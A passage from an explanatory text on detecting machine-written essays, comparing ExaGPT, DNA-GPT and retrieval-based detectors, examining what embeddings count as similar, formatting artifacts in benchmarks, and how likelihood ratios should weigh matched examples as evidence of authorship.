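Koike and colleagues report that ExaGPT leads other detectors by up to 37 points. The largest lead is over DNA-GPT on GPT-4's texts, where DNA-GPT had the weakest result in the table. ExaGPT's lead over LR-GLTR, the best of the other three detectors, is between 2.5 and 8.3 points. ExaGPT came first in only five of the twelve combinations, and LR-GLTR beat it on Reddit texts from all three models. ExaGPT has the best averages because it had fewer very bad results.

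The comparison with RoBERTa needs more care. Koike and colleagues also report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text higher than a random human-written one. AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the texts, not on any threshold. On ChatGPT's WikiHow texts, RoBERTa has an AUROC of 100.0% but an accuracy of only 50.0%, the practical minimum.

These two numbers can both be right only if the threshold was badly placed. RoBERTa's AUROC rounds to 100.0%, so it separated the human-written texts from the machine-written ones almost perfectly. Some threshold that wrongly flags 1% of those human-written texts would catch at least 95% of the machine-written ones, for an accuracy of 97% or more. Presumably Koike and colleagues set the threshold on other texts and it didn't work well on these.

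ExaGPT's own figures have changed in a similar way. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Koike and colleagues reported accuracies of 96.2% on ChatGPT and 83.3% on Dolly-v2. In the final version, accuracy on Dolly-v2 was 12.5 points lower, but the average AUROC, which measures ranking quality, was the same for both models, so the threshold is again the likely reason. A university would face this problem too, since it has to set a threshold before the essays arrive.

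RoBERTa's ranking may also help explain why Dolly-v2 is hard for ExaGPT. On Dolly-v2's texts, RoBERTa's AUROC is 100.0% and ExaGPT's is 90.4%. Some feature of the texts clearly separates Dolly-v2's writing from people's, though it might be a quirk of how the collection was made, and ExaGPT's ten-match votes capture only part of it.

Koike and colleagues also compared ExaGPT with Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, two strong detectors that measure how predictable a text is and give no explanation. On ChatGPT's texts, ExaGPT did about as well or better. So in this test, a detector could show its examples without losing accuracy.

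Rewording hurt ExaGPT more. When Koike and colleagues ran ChatGPT's texts through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, ExaGPT's average accuracy fell from 92.7% to 76.5%. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, it caught 54% of ChatGPT's texts instead of 86%. ExaGPT outperformed LR-GLTR on paraphrased text only on average, although Koike and colleagues write that it did so consistently. LR-GLTR was more accurate on Reddit texts, and on arXiv texts it scored 96.7% to ExaGPT's 76.4%.

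### Texts that the datastore doesn't cover

In all the tests so far except the paraphrasing one, the datastore held texts of the same kind and from the same model as the texts being tested, a match that a teacher can rarely count on.

Koike and colleagues paired each kind of GPT-4 text with a datastore of another kind, such as Reddit texts with WikiHow articles. Accuracy averaged 56.5% over the twelve mismatched pairings, compared with 92.3% when the kinds matched. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 14% of machine-written texts when the kinds were mismatched, down from about 86% when they matched.

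They then built a datastore of the same size with equal parts of all four kinds of text, and accuracy recovered to 83.6%. This is encouraging for a university that knows what its students write, because it can collect examples of each genre. The result does not show that ExaGPT works on unfamiliar genres, because a quarter of the mixed datastore was the same kind of text as the passages being tested.

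The remaining loss likely comes from spans of the other kinds of text that are among the ten nearest and have misleading labels. Having fewer relevant examples is probably not the cause, because in a separate test on ChatGPT's texts, 500 pairs of the right kind gave nearly the same AUROC as 2,000.

For the choice of model, they used only arXiv texts. The rows here are datastores and the columns are the texts tested, again with accuracy at a 1% false-positive rate:

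| Datastore | ChatGPT's texts | GPT-4's texts | Dolly-v2's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 95.8% | 84.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | 66.6% | 98.7% | 51.5% |
| Dolly-v2 | 69.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| All three | 91.4% | 95.6% | 52.9% |

Examples from ChatGPT work fairly well for detecting GPT-4's texts, but examples from GPT-4 work much less well for detecting ChatGPT's. Neither helps detect Dolly-v2's texts. Koike and colleagues describe the mixed datastores' performance as consistently strong, which is true for ChatGPT and GPT-4. But the mixed datastore detects only about 7% of Dolly-v2's texts, even though a third of its machine-written examples come from Dolly-v2.

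All three models date from 2022 and 2023, and Koike and colleagues report no results for later ones. A student handing in an essay in 2026 is very unlikely to have used any of them. The 92.7% is therefore a poor guide to how well ExaGPT would work on text from current models, and the table gives little reason to assume that examples from older models would be useful for judging it.

A nearest-neighbour detector is simple to update for a new model. Developers can generate texts with the model, compute their embeddings and add them to the datastore, without retraining a network. They would also have to recheck the threshold, and repeat the whole process for every model that students might use.

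### The cost of the search

A large datastore of spans needs a lot of memory. The 2,000 pairs of WikiHow texts contain 36 million spans. ExaGPT's version of BERT produces 1,024 numbers per span, so the embeddings alone fill about 147 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Koike and colleagues measured the search's graphics-card memory use at 162.2 gigabytes and its delay at 14.6 seconds. They ran their experiments on four professional graphics cards.

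| Datastore and search | Memory | Delay | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pairs | 162.2 GB | 14.6 s | 99.5% |
| 500 pairs | 54.7 GB | 5.81 s | 99.4% |
| 500 pairs, approximate search | 20.2 GB | 1.22 s | 97.8% |

The approximate search makes ExaGPT much more practical by storing compressed embeddings and looking only in the most promising parts of the datastore, but it can miss some of the true nearest neighbours. Koike and colleagues call the resulting loss moderate, but they report only AUROC for it, and a small fall in AUROC can accompany a larger loss of performance at a strict threshold. In their paraphrasing test, AUROC was similar for Wikipedia texts (98.0%) and arXiv texts (97.7%), but accuracy was 86.5% for Wikipedia and 76.4% for arXiv.

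The approximation also slightly affects the explanation, because the matches shown on the screen may not be the ten closest passages in the datastore. They are still the ones counted in the vote.

### DNA-GPT, which generates its own examples

*DNA-GPT* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that works without a datastore. A program cuts the questioned text in the middle and gives only the first part to a language model, which writes a new ending. The program then compares the new ending with the original one. The reasoning is that if a model wrote the original, a model continuing from the same opening should often produce the same phrases.

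*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), a test of detectors on peer reviews, describes two versions of the comparison. One counts the runs of words that the original and new endings share, which requires only the model's output. The other compares probabilities, so it requires access to the numbers inside the model.

Only the word-counting version produces output that a teacher can read. Koike and colleagues built a display for it that shows the shared phrases in blue, and more blue means that the text is more likely to be machine-written. The program ignores capitalization and word endings when matching phrases, but the words must otherwise be the same. ExaGPT can also match a span that expresses a similar idea in other words.

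With ChatGPT and GPT-4, Koike and colleagues kept the first 70% of each text and generated ten new endings. With Dolly-v2, they kept half and generated five. They also gave DNA-GPT the prompt and temperature used to generate each machine-written text, which a teacher would not know. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks words. Even with this help, DNA-GPT's AUROC on GPT-4's texts averaged 57.3%, close to guessing. On the Wikipedia articles it was 40.3%, so DNA-GPT tended to rank human-written articles as more machine-like than GPT-4's.

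This method probably works less well on text generated with more randomness. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested a variant of DNA-GPT in which the model rewrites an excerpt, and got quite poor results except on texts generated with little randomness. With little randomness, a model tends to repeat itself, but at ordinary settings two answers to the same prompt can share few long phrases. The paper itself interprets the poor results as a sign that its setup differed too much from the one DNA-GPT was designed for.

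In principle, DNA-GPT has an advantage with new models because it needs only access to the model, not a collection of examples. The endings it generates also continue the student's opening, so they are on the same topic, whereas ExaGPT's datastore may not contain passages on that topic. But to use DNA-GPT, someone has to guess which model the student used.

DNA-GPT also has no human-written endings to compare with, so the similarities it finds may come from the topic rather than the model. Putting the essay question to a chatbot has the same weakness. When DNA-GPT's verdict is "human", readers have even less to look at, because the only evidence is that few phrases are blue. ExaGPT can at least show human-written passages that resemble the essay.

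## What the retrieval counts as similar

The ten matches that ExaGPT displays for a span depend on its embedding and on the formula that compares embeddings. That formula, cosine similarity, compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(q, x) = \frac{\sum_f q_f\,x_f}{\sqrt{\sum_f q_f^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_f x_f^2}}$$

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. With q = (3, 4) and x = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both q and x have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. With x = (6, 8), the similarity is 1, because x is q doubled. But the straight-line distance from q is 5 for (6, 8) and only about 1.4 for (4, 3), so ranking by distance would make (4, 3) the nearest neighbour instead of (6, 8).

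Whether a similarity of 0.9 is high depends on the embedding. Two texts represented as (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. If the embedding adds a third number, 3, to every text, they become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and their similarity is 0.9 although the difference between them hasn't changed. The matches for ExaGPT's span about a 1993 novel scored between 0.89 and 0.92. To judge whether that is close, a teacher would need to know what two unrelated spans usually score. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that cosine similarity has no obvious cut-off for deciding that two texts have the same author.

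### One sentence with three nearest neighbours

Suppose a student writes, "The plague didn't just kill peasants, it made the survivors expensive." Each of these sentences resembles it in a different way:

| Similar in | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Wording | Survivors of the plague made just enough to buy expensive bread from peasants. |
| Topic | After 1348, English landlords raised wages because few labourers remained. |
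| Style | Streaming isn't only cheaper than CDs, it's ruined the album. |

A program that counts shared words would pick the sentence about bread, and an embedding trained to match meaning would probably pick the one about wages. The sentence about streaming shares almost no words with the student's, but it has the same contractions, the same comma between two main clauses and the same blunt tone. It would rank first only if the embedding gave these habits a lot of weight.

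The layer of BERT that ExaGPT uses balances wording and meaning, but Koike and colleagues don't mention style as a reason for choosing it. Three of the matches for the span about the novel share its phrase "tells the story of". ExaGPT also uses a version of BERT that converts all text to lower case, so the search can't distinguish a student who writes "i" from one who writes "I".

A match on topic is weak evidence of authorship, because people and language models write about the same topics. If a datastore held one human-written and one machine-written essay on every question, both would be about equally close in topic to a new essay on that question, and the vote would depend on something other than topic. M4 partly provides this balance by pairing human and machine texts. A university's own datastore could easily be less balanced. If its human half came from last year's essays on the Roman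 Empire and its machine half from a chatbot's answers to this year's question on the plague, a search with a student's own essay on the plague would return mostly machine-written passages.

A classifier can learn this kind of shortcut and still do well in ordinary tests. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained a network to tell two English translations of the Bible apart, using different passages from each. The network reached 94.9% accuracy on test passages divided in the same way, but only 55.3%, close to guessing, when the test used the same passages from both translations and content could not help. A network trained on the same passages from both translations reached 86.7% and did about as well whichever way the test passages were divided.

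They then checked how much content remained in each network's internal representation. They trained a small additional mapping and used a passage in one translation to retrieve the same passage in another. This worked more than 70% of the time for the network trained on different passages, and less than 10% of the time for the one trained on shared passages. The networks learned to ignore content only if it didn't help them classify.

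A test on scientific abstracts shows how a topical match can point to the wrong author. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier to recognize authors by style, with a ceiling of 53.2% accuracy. The researchers also had a language model write new abstracts from the same outlines in a neutral style. The classifier still assigned 31.0% of these to the original authors.

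### Training an embedding to discount the topic

Style embeddings are meant to place texts close together if they are written in the same way, whatever they are about. Since few texts have labels for style, most developers use authorship instead, on the assumption that one person's texts share a style. They train the network on triples consisting of a reference text r, a text p that should be near it and a text n that should be farther away. The training reduces the triplet loss

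$$\max\big(d(r, p) - d(r, n) + m,\; 0\big)$$

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin. With m = 0.5, a triple with d(r, p) = 0.6 and d(r, n) = 0.4 has a loss of 0.7. The loss reaches zero once n is at least 0.5 farther from r than p is.

LUAR, a widely used model from 2021, was trained on Reddit comments with a related method that treats texts by the same author as similar and texts by different authors as dissimilar. Systems that identify authors compare texts by cosine similarity in LUAR's space, and *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (Alshomary, Ri and colleagues, 2024) builds written explanations on it. But this kind of training doesn't stop a network from using topic words, such as "bike" to recognize someone who comments mainly on cycling.

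Wegmann and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by choosing as n a comment by another author from the same Reddit conversation as r. The two comments are then likely to share a topic, so topic no longer helps to separate them. The researchers made 210,000 such triples. For comparison, they trained other networks with n taken from anywhere on Reddit. The comparison network recognized the author's other comment 77% of the time when the alternative was random, but only 59% of the time when it came from the same conversation. The network trained on same-conversation triples scored 70% on the random test, where topic helps, and 68% on the same-conversation test.

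Wegmann and colleagues also built a test that forces a choice between style and content. For example, the network has to match an informal sentence with either an informal sentence about something else, which is the correct answer, or a formal paraphrase of the original. RoBERTa was right 5% of the time before this training. The best trained network was right 42% of the time, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

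The average combines very different scores for different kinds of style. The network scored 69% on formal and informal sentences, 24% on simple and complex ones, and only 4% on contractions. The test is hard because a paraphrase that differs only in "didn't" and "did not" uses nearly the same words as the original. But a retrieval system faces the same difficulty if its datastore includes a close paraphrase of the student's passage.

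Later developers wrote training examples to order. *StyleDistance* (2024) uses synthetic sentences that express the same content in different styles, and reports that only models trained for independence from content represent style more strongly than content. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, compared 40 models on 96 datasets. Two of their tests pull in different directions:

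| Embedding | Ordering texts by style | Finding an author's other texts |
|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 44.0 | 49.6 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' network | 33.8 | 45.9 |
| LUAR (the better version at finding authors) | 19.8 | 77.6 |
| BERT | 21.6 | 58.9 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, trained to match meaning | 14.6 | 49.0 |

Some of the ordering tasks include a decoy on the same topic, and embeddings that follow topic get those tasks wrong. The score for finding authors would be 100 if a text by the right author always came first in the results and 50 if it always came second. LUAR is by far the best at finding authors but among the weaker models at ordering by style. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that LUAR may benefit from content. The embedding trained on meaning finds authors about as well as StyleDistance does, presumably in part because people keep returning to the same subjects.

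BERT does fairly well in both tests without training on style, so ExaGPT's matches probably reflect style to some extent. The comparison is rough because the table's results come from the last layer of a version of BERT that keeps capital letters, whereas ExaGPT uses the second layer.

It may not be possible to remove topic completely without losing evidence about the author. One approach is to hide topic words before comparing texts. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which hiding all common nouns barely changed accuracy across topics but lowered it by 14.3 percentage points on texts from a single domain. A writer's choice of noun depends partly on the subject and partly on the writer. By contrast, *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) hid content words during training, ran other tests, and concluded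 that the features learned by networks trained to represent authorship are substantially stylistic.

Measuring style also takes more text than a single span provides. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), LUAR scored two sets of blog posts by the same author as more similar than two sets by different authors 96% of the time when each set had five posts, but only 76% of the time when each had one. ExaGPT's spans have at most 20 tokens, so even a good style embedding would have little text to measure.

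### Matches that look similar to people

A match can be close in the classifier's representation and still look irrelevant to the person using it. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with images in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. Case-based decision support shows people labelled examples to help them classify a new item.

A network trained to tell butterflies from moths only has to put them on opposite sides of a boundary. This training doesn't control how it arranges the butterflies among themselves, so two that look quite different can end up as nearest neighbours. The network may also rely on patterns that people can't see.

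Developers could instead search for examples with a separate model trained to imitate human judgements of similarity. Liu and colleagues object that the examples would then come from a representation that played no part in the verdict, which they call "persuasion rather than justification". They trained one network for both purposes by minimizing

$$\lambda \times \text{classification loss} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{triplet loss}$$

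with λ = 0.5. The triples came from people who saw a reference image and two others and chose the one that looked more like it. Eighty people made 4,000 such choices for butterflies and moths, and 100 people made 2,000 for chest X-rays with or without pneumonia. None of this required knowing the right class.

In the main experiment, new participants classified images using one example from each class, without seeing the network's prediction. The examples were random, nearest according to the network trained only to classify, or nearest according to the network trained on both tasks. Participants in the X-ray study had no medical training.

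| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest, network trained only to classify | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest, network also trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The network trained only to classify was right about 97% of the time in both tasks, yet people judged butterflies much less accurately with its nearest examples than with random ones. Examples from a network trained on human judgements raised people's accuracy by 17.8 and 13.2 percentage points over random examples in the two tasks. No group worked without examples, so the experiment can't show whether random examples helped people.

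Surprisingly, the better examples looked only slightly more similar. When other participants compared the two networks' nearest examples from the predicted class, they preferred those of the network trained on human judgements 53.2% of the time for butterflies. For X-rays the figure was 51.6%, which could easily be chance. The benefit probably came from the contrast between the two classes' examples. People choosing between two classes need the example from the right class to look closer than the other one, but this comparison covered only the predicted class.

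Liu and colleagues also tried a one-sided display, which paired the nearest example from the predicted class with the farthest one from the other class. Accuracy rose to 97.8% for butterflies and 90.0% for X-rays with the network trained on human judgements. They don't recommend this display, because it would push people towards the network's mistakes as strongly as towards its correct predictions.

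Before these studies, they ran a simulation with fictional insects whose class depended on head and body size, not tail length or texture. A simulated person who gave all four features equal weight classified 92.9% of the insects correctly with examples from the ordinary network and 100% with examples from the network trained on that person's judgements. For a simulated person who looked only at tail and texture, the figures were 75.3% and 75.9%. Learning a person's sense of similarity is therefore useful only if that person compares things by features relevant to the right answer.

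This is the main obstacle to using the method in a text detector. If developers train the embedding by asking teachers which of two passages is more like a third, and the teachers answer by topic, the embedding will learn to retrieve passages on the same topic. Those passages will look convincing but give little evidence of who wrote the essay. In the simulation, removing judgements in which the person had picked the image from the wrong class improved decisions. Developers could partly address the problem by doing the same with passages of known origin.

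### Similarities that the display hides

Some of the regularities that style embeddings pick up have little to do with writing. When Wegmann and colleagues sorted comments into seven clusters by their embeddings, 90% of the comments in one cluster used a type of apostrophe that almost never occurred in the others. Which apostrophe someone types may depend mostly on their phone. In another cluster, 72% of the comments contained line breaks, compared with 22% elsewhere.

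Such details can separate human from machine texts almost perfectly if the two came through different channels. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of scientific texts from six collections, including M4's arXiv abstracts. They gave a simple classifier 27 superficial features, such as document length and the rates of punctuation, digits and line breaks, but not which words a text contained. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997.

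For the three sets of arXiv abstracts, the main reason was formatting. The human-written abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, at about 76 characters per line, while the machine-written ones were unbroken blocks of text, just as the model had produced them. In M4, every human-written abstract contained a double space, compared with 2.2% of the machine-written ones. After the researchers standardized the formatting, the classifier's score fell from 0.995 to 0.746 on M4's abstracts but barely changed on the other seven sets. In some of those seven, the difference was in average word length, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard as a real difference between human and machine prose.

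They then tested whether existing detectors rely on the formatting. They gave machine-written texts the line breaks, spacing, quotation marks and dashes of the human-written ones without changing a word. As a control, they gave the same texts typical machine formatting. For one public detector, trained to recognize ChatGPT's output, the human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of its correct "machine" verdicts on arXiv abstracts, beyond the control's effect.

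The paper's abstract gives this figure as 20–27%, but in the results those numbers are the average drop in the detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average drop is the safer measure because the detector initially recognized only 32% to 44% of the machine-written abstracts, and the ones it recognized may have had the most machine-like formatting. The average score from RADAR, a detector trained to withstand paraphrasing, barely dropped.

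In one collection, only the machine-written texts had line breaks. The effect on the ChatGPT detector was reversed there, as expected if the detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing.

Formatting is probably not the only cue of this kind. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) found that the features that most influenced a detector's verdicts differed markedly between two benchmark collections. This suggests that detectors partly learn how a particular collection was put together.

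Neither study looked at retrieved examples, so applying their findings to retrieval is an inference. If an embedding responds to formatting, a search may match an essay to human-written passages because they all contain line breaks. A display that reflows the text would hide those line breaks. The teacher would see ten passages labeled "human", look for a resemblance in the wording and quite possibly find one. Swapping the labels would still reverse the verdict, so the explanation would pass that test of faithfulness even though the teacher couldn't see why the passages matched.

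How far this applies to ExaGPT depends on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained two networks on M4's arXiv abstracts. RoBERTa, whose tokenizer keeps line breaks, scored 0.996, and DeBERTa, whose tokenizer discards them, scored 0.687. This may partly explain why RoBERTa ranked arXiv texts almost perfectly in Koike and colleagues' tests. BERT's standard tokenizer also discards line breaks and repeated spaces, so ExaGPT's matches probably don't depend on them, and that makes its high accuracy on GPT-4's arXiv abstracts more impressive. The tokenizer does keep curly quotation marks and long dashes, so these could still affect the matches.

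Developers of a retrieval system could run the same kind of test by changing only an essay's formatting and searching again. If different passages come back, the formatting affected which ones counted as similar. Standardizing the format of every text before computing embeddings would remove that cue. In Voznyuk and Grabovoy's experiments, RoBERTa trained on the raw arXiv abstracts scored 0.333 on four collections without the formatting difference, because it gave every text the same label. After training on standardized text, it averaged 0.652, which is still far from reliable.

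## What a match shows about who wrote a text

Even if a search matched texts only on style, and not on topic or formatting, a teacher would still need to know how strongly a match indicates who wrote a text. Forensic scientists who compare glass fragments, voices or texts follow the rule that similarity counts as evidence only in relation to typicality. For texts, a feature's typicality is how common it is in writing by other possible authors.

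Say a student's essay and a chatbot's answer to the same question share two phrases. "On the other hand" appears in 40% of the chatbot's answers to that question and 20% of students' own answers. "The grim arithmetic of labour" appears in 5% of the chatbot's answers and 0.1% of students'. The second phrase is stronger evidence that the chatbot wrote the essay, even though the chatbot uses it much less often, because hardly any student would write it unaided.

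The likelihood ratio expresses this as one number. It is how probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{machine})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{human})}$$

The first phrase has a ratio of 40/20, or 2, and the second has a ratio of 5/0.1, or 50. The numerator reflects similarity, and the denominator reflects typicality. A ratio of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 favours a human author.

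The ratio is not yet the probability that a machine wrote the essay. That also depends on how likely machine authorship was before anyone looked at the evidence:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times LR$$

The 2015 reporting guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes therefore has experts report the ratio and leave the final probability to the court, which knows the rest of the evidence.

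The denominator depends on who else could have written the text. A mention of the Statute of Labourers is unusual in English prose generally, but not in essays on the plague in England. The right comparison is with essays by other students who answered the same question after taking the same course. A broader comparison makes shared phrases look rarer than they are, and so more incriminating.

### Twelve ordinary expressions in the Unabomber manifesto

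Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people in the United States with bombs between 1978 and 1995. In 1995 the Washington Post published his 35,000-word manifesto, and his brother contacted the FBI because the writing resembled Kaczynski's. In *Author Identification, Idiolect, and Linguistic Uniqueness*, the linguist Malcolm Coulthard (2004) describes the dispute that followed over the language.

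According to Coulthard, the FBI compared the manifesto with a 300-word newspaper article that Kaczynski had written about ten years earlier, and pointed to shared words and phrases. A linguist for the defence objected that anyone arguing about such a subject might use them. She singled out twelve items, including "clearly", "moreover", "presumably" and "at any rate". FBI analysts then searched the web and found about three million documents with at least one of the twelve. Only 69 contained all twelve, and every one was a copy of the manifesto.

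The combination is unusual even though each expression is common. The defence had picked the twelve items, so the FBI couldn't have selected the most unusual ones. Still, the search probably made the combination look rarer than it is, because most web pages are short and a long document has many more chances to include each expression. If each item had a 10% chance of appearing in an ordinary page, independently of the others, all twelve would appear in one page in a trillion. If each had a 50% chance of appearing in a long political essay, all twelve would appear in one essay in 4,096.

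The fair comparison is therefore with other long essays, and the web of the 1990s may not have held many. If it held 1,000 and none contained the combination, the true rate among such essays could still be about 0.3%. Even at that rate, if Kaczynski had only an even chance of using all twelve, the combination would be more than 160 times as likely in an essay by him as in one by someone else. That is strong evidence, though far weaker than it would seem from one match in three million. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998, so no jury weighed it.

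Coulthard also shows how quickly a phrase becomes rare as it gets longer. He searched the web for longer and longer pieces of the sentence "I asked her if I could carry her bags". The first two words returned about two million pages, the first eight returned only a handful, and the full sentence returned none. So a long exact match can be good evidence of copying even if every word in it is ordinary.

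Kaczynski's habits were his own, but millions of people use the same chatbot and read the phrases it often uses. If they start using those phrases themselves, the phrases become more common in human writing and the likelihood ratio falls. A ratio measured on essays from 2022 could therefore be too high for essays written in 2026.

### Eight machine-written matches in ten

The ten matches behind a span in ExaGPT's display can be turned into a rough likelihood ratio. If the datastore holds equal amounts of human and machine text, the share of machine-written neighbours, s, depends on how densely each kind is packed around the span. Eight in ten suggests that machine text is about four times as dense there:

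$$LR \approx \frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

If the datastore isn't balanced, the ratio has to be divided by the imbalance. With three machine-written spans for every human-written one, three in four neighbours would be machine-written even if the evidence favoured neither side. If eight in ten were machine-written, the ratio would be only 4/3.

Suppose one essay in ten is machine-written. The odds before the evidence are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Counting 1,000 essays gives the same result. If 40% of the 100 machine-written essays and 10% of the 900 human-written ones produce evidence like this, the teacher sees it in 40 machine-written and 90 human-written essays, so 40 of those 130, or 31%, are machine-written.

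| Share of essays that are machine-written | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% |

If eight of the ten closest matches to a student's text are machine-written, a teacher who reads this as an 80% chance that the student used a machine is assuming, probably without noticing, that half the class did. The developers made half the datastore machine-written, but the proportion in a class may be different.

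The ratio of 4 is also only an estimate from ten passages. If they were ten independent draws, a 95% confidence interval for the true local share would run from 44% to 97%. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.8 to 39, and the probability anywhere from 8% to 81%. If all ten passages had matched, the same formula would give an infinite ratio, but ten passages are too few to justify certainty. On the same assumptions, the true ratio could still be as low as 2.2.

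### Why the ratios cannot be multiplied

An essay has many spans, so a teacher might hope to combine weak evidence from each. Suppose five spans each have eight machine-written matches in ten, a ratio of 4 to 1. Multiplying the five ratios gives 1,024 to 1, which would raise a 10% chance of machine authorship to 99%.

This is correct only if the spans provide independent evidence. The exact rule for two spans is

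$$LR(t_1, t_2) = LR(t_1) \times LR(t_2 \mid t_1)$$

where the last factor compares how probable the second result is under each hypothesis once the first is known. If two spans of 19 tokens have 18 tokens in common, their matches will be nearly the same whoever wrote the essay. The second factor is then close to 1, and the second span adds almost nothing.

The spans ExaGPT chooses don't overlap, but they all come from one writer, usually on one topic. Imagine that a fifth of students write in a formal way that resembles a chatbot's. In these students' writing and in the chatbot's, 80% of spans have mostly machine-written matches. In the other students' writing, only 5% do. The average over all students is 20%, so a span of this kind is 4 times (80/20) as likely in the chatbot's writing as in a student's.

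The chance that all five spans have such matches is 33% (0.8 to the fifth power) for both a chatbot's essay and an essay by one of the formal students. Formal students are a fifth of all students, and the others add almost nothing, so the chance for a student's essay is 6.6%. The ratio is therefore 5 instead of the 1,024 that comes from multiplying the ratios for the five spans, and the probability of machine authorship rises from 10% to 36% instead of 99%. A longer essay wouldn't help, since no number of spans could separate the chatbot from students who write just like it.

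Matches can also be related because they come from the same documents in the datastore. If the ten matches for each of the five spans all come from the same three chatbot essays, the teacher's fifty matches show a resemblance to only three texts.

It is better to measure one ratio for the whole essay. ExaGPT already averages the spans' scores into one number. Its developers could run it on many essays of known origin and compare how often human-written and machine-written ones get a score similar to that of the essay in question. Each essay contributes one score, so the ratio reflects how the spans within an essay depend on one another.

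The verdict itself has a ratio of this kind, the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags divided by its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, ExaGPT's ratio was about 86 on ChatGPT's texts with a matching datastore, but only 14 on GPT-4's texts with a datastore of the wrong genre.

### Labelled texts and fresh chatbot answers

What a match can prove also depends on its source. A datastore of labelled texts holds both human and machine writing, so it provides evidence of both similarity and typicality. For a teacher, the best datastore would contain answers to similar questions from similar students. But its matches can show only whether an essay is more like the human texts or the machine texts, and they can't connect the student who submitted it with a chatbot.

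A fresh answer to the same prompt, the kind of match DNA-GPT uses, is more relevant to the case because it shows what the student might have received. But on its own it gives only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a match if a model wrote the text.

A teacher could use answers written under supervision to estimate the ratio's denominator, which is how often students make an argument without a chatbot. Suppose the teacher finds an argument in 12 of 20 chatbot answers and 3 of 30 supervised answers. The shares are 60% and 10%, so the ratio is about 6. A single chatbot answer wouldn't show whether the chatbot makes the argument often or only happened to make it that time.

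The teacher should also choose the features before counting them. Two essays on the same question contain hundreds of phrases and will nearly always share a few. If the teacher first notices a shared phrase in one chatbot answer, they should check whether it appears in new answers and leave out the original, which is certain to match.

### A provider's log of its own outputs

*Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the company running a chatbot store every text the chatbot produces. When someone submits a text to check, the company searches the store for outputs with a similar meaning and flags the text if the closest one is similar enough.

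Matching on meaning is meant to catch students who reword a model's output. Krishna and colleagues tested this with DIPPER, the paraphrasing model that also reduced ExaGPT's accuracy, and a store of 15 million outputs from one language model. The search detected 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts, depending on the setting, at a false-positive rate of 1%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio between 80 and 97. A long passage that matched an output word for word would be much stronger evidence.

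A match in an AI provider's logs is the closest equivalent to the matched source in a plagiarism report. The logged output has a date, and the provider may know which account requested it. If the student's account received the same 300 words the night before the deadline, there are few innocent explanations.

Proofreading remains a possible explanation for a match. A student who writes an essay and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar will leave a nearly identical text in the log. The match would be genuine, even though the student wrote the essay. To tell proofreading from generation, the provider would have to look at what the student typed as well as what the chatbot returned. Dates matter too, because a teacher may create a matching entry by pasting the essay into a chatbot after the student has handed it in.

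A commercial provider's log could also be far larger than 15 million outputs, which would make accidental matches more likely. Suppose 1% of human-written texts match something in a log of 15 million outputs, and each stored output is an independent chance of a match. If the log were a thousand times larger and the threshold stayed the same, almost every human-written text would match something. The real increase would be smaller because outputs repeat one another, but the provider would still have to require closer matches, and would then miss more paraphrases.

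Finding no match is only weak evidence that the student didn't use a model, because the student may have used another company's model or run one on a laptop. Suppose half of machine-written essays come from this provider and its search catches 90% of those. The search then finds no match for 55% of all machine-written essays and 99% of human-written ones. The ratio of these two rates is 0.56, so finding no match lowers a 10% chance of machine authorship only to about 6%.

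Privacy is another obstacle, because a searchable log of private conversations would be dangerous if outsiders could read the matches. A provider could reply only "match" or "no match", but then the teacher would again have only a verdict, with no matching text to inspect.

### When matches to human writing point to a machine

A close match to human writing counts towards a "human" verdict in a labelled datastore, but can count against one when the match is found on the web. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) searches a large collection of web text for exact or near matches to stretches of a questioned text. Its creativity index rises with the share of the text that has no such match.

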